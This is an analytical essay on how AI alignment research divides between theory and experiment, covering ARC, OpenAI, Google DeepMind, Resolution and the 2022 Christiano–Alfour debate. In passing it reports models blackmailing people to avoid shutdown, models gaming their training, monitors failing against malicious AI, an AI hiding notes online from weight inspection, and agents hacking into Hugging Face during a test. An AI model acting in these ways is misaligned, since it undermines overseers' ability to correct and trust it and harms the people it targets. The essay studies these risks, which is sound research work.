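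The commercial incentive also favors some oversight research over other work. A critic that finds bugs in today's code is useful to customers now, while weak-to-strong training is mainly practice for a future problem. If companies fund research according to its commercial value, they will support oversight experiments up to the point where people can no longer judge current models, and much less work on what comes after. The reports about Superalignment fit this pattern, although a power struggle inside OpenAI could have produced the same shortage.

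Theorists face the opposite problem, since no product fails if they are wrong. ARC acknowledges that its method might "completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". If ARC rejected a method that would have worked, its own research might not reveal the mistake. ARC also had no measurable target for its explanations until 2025.

Theory has its own checks, however. Researchers can find errors in a proof, as happened with prover-estimator debate. ARC's newer goal can also fail visibly. Christiano thought in 2026 that if the current plan was not going to work, there was a significant chance of learning this within six to twelve months. He runs ARC, but outsiders will also be able to see whether the estimators work on trained networks. Theorists can also draw on experience from companies. Christiano said his years of machine-learning work had given him a better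 sense of which assumptions were reasonable in practice.

### Work that crossed the line

If employers determined method, there would be little theory inside the companies and few experiments outside them. There is a fair amount of both.

| | Inside AI companies | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Google DeepMind's work on doubly-efficient debate | ARC's matching sampling principle |
| Experiments | OpenAI's work on critiques and weak-to-strong training | EleutherAI's replication, Redwood Research's tampering tests, ARC's model evaluations |

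Google DeepMind's debate theorems are the best counterexample to a purely commercial explanation. They had no immediate use in a product, and proving them did not require a large model. The company still supported this work, alongside experiments on whether its own models could judge debates. Shah and Farquhar also gave partly methodological reasons for their team's later move towards production.

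ARC's model evaluations showed that an outside group could do experimental work on frontier models, but only with the permission of the companies that built them. While ARC's theorists worked on explanations, other staff tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic had dangerous capabilities. Christiano told TIME that companies had their own good reasons to want such tests, but that his relationships with people at both companies had made access "particularly easy". ARC later spun out the evaluations team as METR, so theory and testing ended up in separate organisations even though neither belonged to an AI company.

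ARC also had a link to the companies. *AI alignment*, a page on Christiano's website, lists him as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Patel says in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of Anthropic's board.

Individual careers suggest that researchers mostly kept the same approach when they changed jobs. Leike favoured testing and improving methods on real systems at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irving combined theorems about debate with plans for experiments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Christiano changed his work when he moved, but he had expected to return to theory. Employers probably had more influence on how many people did each kind of work than on which approach a researcher took. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in 2024,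 whereas Christiano had hoped to hire two researchers in ARC's first year.

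## Arguments for dividing effort between theory and experiment

When Christiano set out the worst-case standard in *My research methodology*, he expected applied work to end up far larger than theoretical work, even if theorists found a very good algorithm. He never argued that most alignment researchers should do theory. Even with such an algorithm, someone would have to write and debug the code, collect the data and adapt the algorithm to real training. Some questions also need measurements. A theorist might show that an aligned method has a limited extra cost, but developers would need to know whether it cost 1.01 times as much as the unaligned one or 101 times.

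He planned to start with theory himself, but wanted experiments to go on in parallel, partly because he saw a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. Teams also needed as much practice as they could get at making alignment methods work on real systems. Experiments might also reveal problems that nobody had thought of, or facts that made alignment easier, and he wanted to know about these early.

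### Christiano's odds in 2026

Christiano gave new estimates in *Returning to ARC*, the post he wrote when he became ARC's executive director in the second half of 2026. He saw a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. A commenter objected that existing methods had already failed to align current models. Christiano agreed that current models are misaligned, but thought that they would not take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder.

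He worried that these methods would fail together. Many researchers adjust training in the hope that models will generalise well, but very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards regardless of these adjustments. Monitoring and AI-assisted supervision stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an untrusted AI points it out. Better tests might reveal either failure, but developers would still need another way to fix it.

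ARC plans to train models against estimates of their own failures. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if every competitive form of training produced models that gamed their training, so the plan could still work if other approaches fail.

He also thinks researchers can't wait for existing methods to fail before looking for an alternative. Even dramatic evidence of danger would probably lead to less than four years of delay. People would spend much of that time on emergencies, and AI might still be poor at conceptual research.

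ARC's plan assumes that everything a network computes has a good explanation and that finding these explanations is feasible. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but gives the second a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

He doesn't want most researchers to follow him. In a footnote, he says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to the most promising new methods. He kept his ties to the companies, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI.

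### What a one-in-ten chance is worth

Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If fifty projects each independently lowered the risk by 2%, together they would bring it from 20% to about 7%.

He did not break the 2% down, but a rough calculation shows how it could fit with a 10% chance of success. Suppose success would halve the risk. If the whole 10% chance were due to ARC's current work, that work would lower the risk by 10% × 50% = 5%, from 20% to 19%. A 2% reduction would mean that only four of the ten percentage points were due to the current work, perhaps because someone might otherwise do the same research later.

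Whether such an unlikely project deserves a share of the effort depends partly on when it fails. Suppose existing methods have a 75% chance of working (the middle of Christiano's range) and a funder can pay for one more project.

- An empirical project also has a 75% chance of working, but it fails in exactly the same cases as existing methods. The chance that something works stays at 75%.
- A theoretical project has only a 10% chance of working, but this chance is the same whether or not existing methods work. It covers a tenth of the remaining 25%, so the chance that something works rises to 77.5%.

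Real projects fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, very fast AI progress could cause existing methods to fail and also leave ARC too little time to finish its work.

The comparison also leaves out cases where a method could have worked but developers used it badly. Suppose this happens in a fifth of the cases where existing methods could work, or 15% of all cases. Empirical work that prevented a fifth of these failures would add 3 percentage points, slightly more than the theoretical project's 2.5. Christiano called this problem one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, and thought it fairly likely that AI would take over because of it. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood Research's tampering tests, also thinks that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

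A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that success could have a downside, because anyone who could find compact explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks could probably use them to build more efficient AI.

### Leaving the hard part to AI researchers

A funder who accepted OpenAI's 2022 plan would put almost all their money into empirical work until AI could do alignment research itself. Leike, now at Anthropic, defended this approach again in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The goal was still to build a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research. He argued that people could check such a model because they are experts in the work it does, and that the model could work out how to align a superintelligence if people could.

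If Leike is right, human theorists may be spending years on problems that AI could soon work through much faster. He could point to progress in that direction at Anthropic, where people wrote most of the code for alignment research at the start of 2025 and Claude later wrote almost all of it. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

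Leike also reported that simple changes to training were very effective. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but this behaviour had been close to zero in Anthropic's tests since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can measure progress on many alignment problems, including weak-to-strong generalization. For problems that need judgement about which ideas to pursue, he suggested having AI try many ideas, pick out the most interesting results and replicate them many times.

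Leike conceded that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. A reader added that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If so, having the model replicate a result many times would not expose a shared error in judgement. Christiano's worry about methods that fail together therefore applies to automated researchers too. Theorists who don't rely on those models could provide an independent check, though ARC itself already uses AI extensively.

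### Theory that experiments can test

Irving wants theorists and experimenters to work much more closely together. At the UK AI Security Institute, he and his colleagues looked for theorems whose conditions experiments could test, as in the institute's sketch of a safety case for debate. In 2026, he and some of those colleagues founded the non-profit Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under Resolution's original name, Sequent.

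Irving argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies' evidence comes from models that are not yet superhuman, and that behaviour could change abruptly once they are. He described DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, which had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After his team trained it to write poetry, it would write viciously racist poems.

He described three ways to get evidence about superhuman AI in advance. Researchers can train the most capable model possible, design a small experiment that reproduces a problem they expect later, or write down a mathematical model of the future system. Companies mostly do the first, so he wants Resolution to do more of the other two. He said the companies do hardly any theory, although Google DeepMind's debate theorems, some of which he helped to prove, are an exception.

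Resolution hopes to prove that a training method's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. It would prove this under simplifying assumptions, because it does not expect to prove it for neural networks, and then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. One theory could also fill a gap in another. For example, debate might be safe at equilibrium, but that helps only if ordinary training reaches equilibrium, and a theory of how networks learn might show whether it does.

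Irving also responds to Leike's plan for automation, arguing that AI might speed up theory more than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Theorems could also help people decide which automated experiments are worth running. But Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. An AI could prove a theorem correctly but choose assumptions that make it uninformative about real models.

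ARC concentrates on one plan, whereas Resolution intends to pursue several because it considers none of them highly likely to work. If five approaches each had a 10% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That chance would be lower if the approaches shared a mistaken assumption or if time ran out for all of them.

### Whether either can be ready in time

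Gabriel Alfour, who works at the AI safety company Conjecture, doubted that more alignment research of either kind would be enough. He debated the question with Christiano in December 2022, and Conjecture published the transcript. Alfour argued that people are bad at breaking abstract ideas such as "intelligence" into parts they can study, and bad at agreeing about them, which makes it hard for theorists to tell whether they are making progress. Experiments give clearer feedback, but he expected methods that worked in the laboratory to fail once AI was acting in the world. For instance, an AI might start keeping notes on the internet, where tools that examine its weights would miss them. He also thought competition between companies left too little time to solve these problems.

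Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly study in advance how AI exploits flaws in its reward, and measure whether their fixes worked. He was less sure about models that deliberately deceive their trainers, but thought that if the problem arose, there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it too.

Alfour then imagined an AI that learns to plan years ahead while its AI supervisors can still judge only the next day. Christiano asked why the supervisors would not gain the same ability, since he expected both to be parts of one model trained on the same data. Alfour answered that an AI acting in the world might find new ways of thinking that its training did little to control. Christiano wanted a specific mechanism, and they did not settle the question.

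They also disagreed about how much money would help. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5–50% of total investment in AI, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%, and thought that funders would struggle to identify useful research. If he is right, moving researchers between theory and experiment would make little difference, and slowing AI development would matter more. Irving also supports a slowdown, and told 80,000 Hours that the right time for one was "now". Resolution's research could support the case for a slowdown even if it finds no solution, because its founders also hope to show where alignment is hard and think they can say so more loudly from outside the companies.

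### What researchers learn when methods fail

In 2021, Christiano valued experiments partly because they might reveal unexpected problems. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that he would not bet on failures showing researchers how to fix their methods. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. Christiano thought a model trying to take over the US government need not differ from such agents in any conceptually interesting way and could be doing the same kind of thing with more ability.

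This is compatible with what he told Alfour in 2022, because an experiment can show whether a fix works without suggesting a new one. But the history of debate suggests that a failed experiment can sometimes also lead to a new fix. The general concern about obfuscated arguments was older, but Irving recalled that the problem "was found first in empirics", when it stalled OpenAI's debates between people. Theorists later designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it.

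That example may not apply to the failures Christiano had in mind. The debate experiments exposed a weakness in a set of rules that researchers could then change. He thinks researchers already know what goes wrong when a model pursues reward in ways its developers did not intend, but lack a method to prevent it.

One commenter on his post had the impression, without having measured it, that all the companies' models had caused hacking incidents at similar rates in 2026, although the companies had used different alignment methods and invested different amounts in them. If this is correct, the differences between those methods did little to prevent such incidents, which would be evidence against Leike's claim that simple changes to training are very effective. Researchers would have learned from the failures which efforts were not helping, but they would still have to find a better method.
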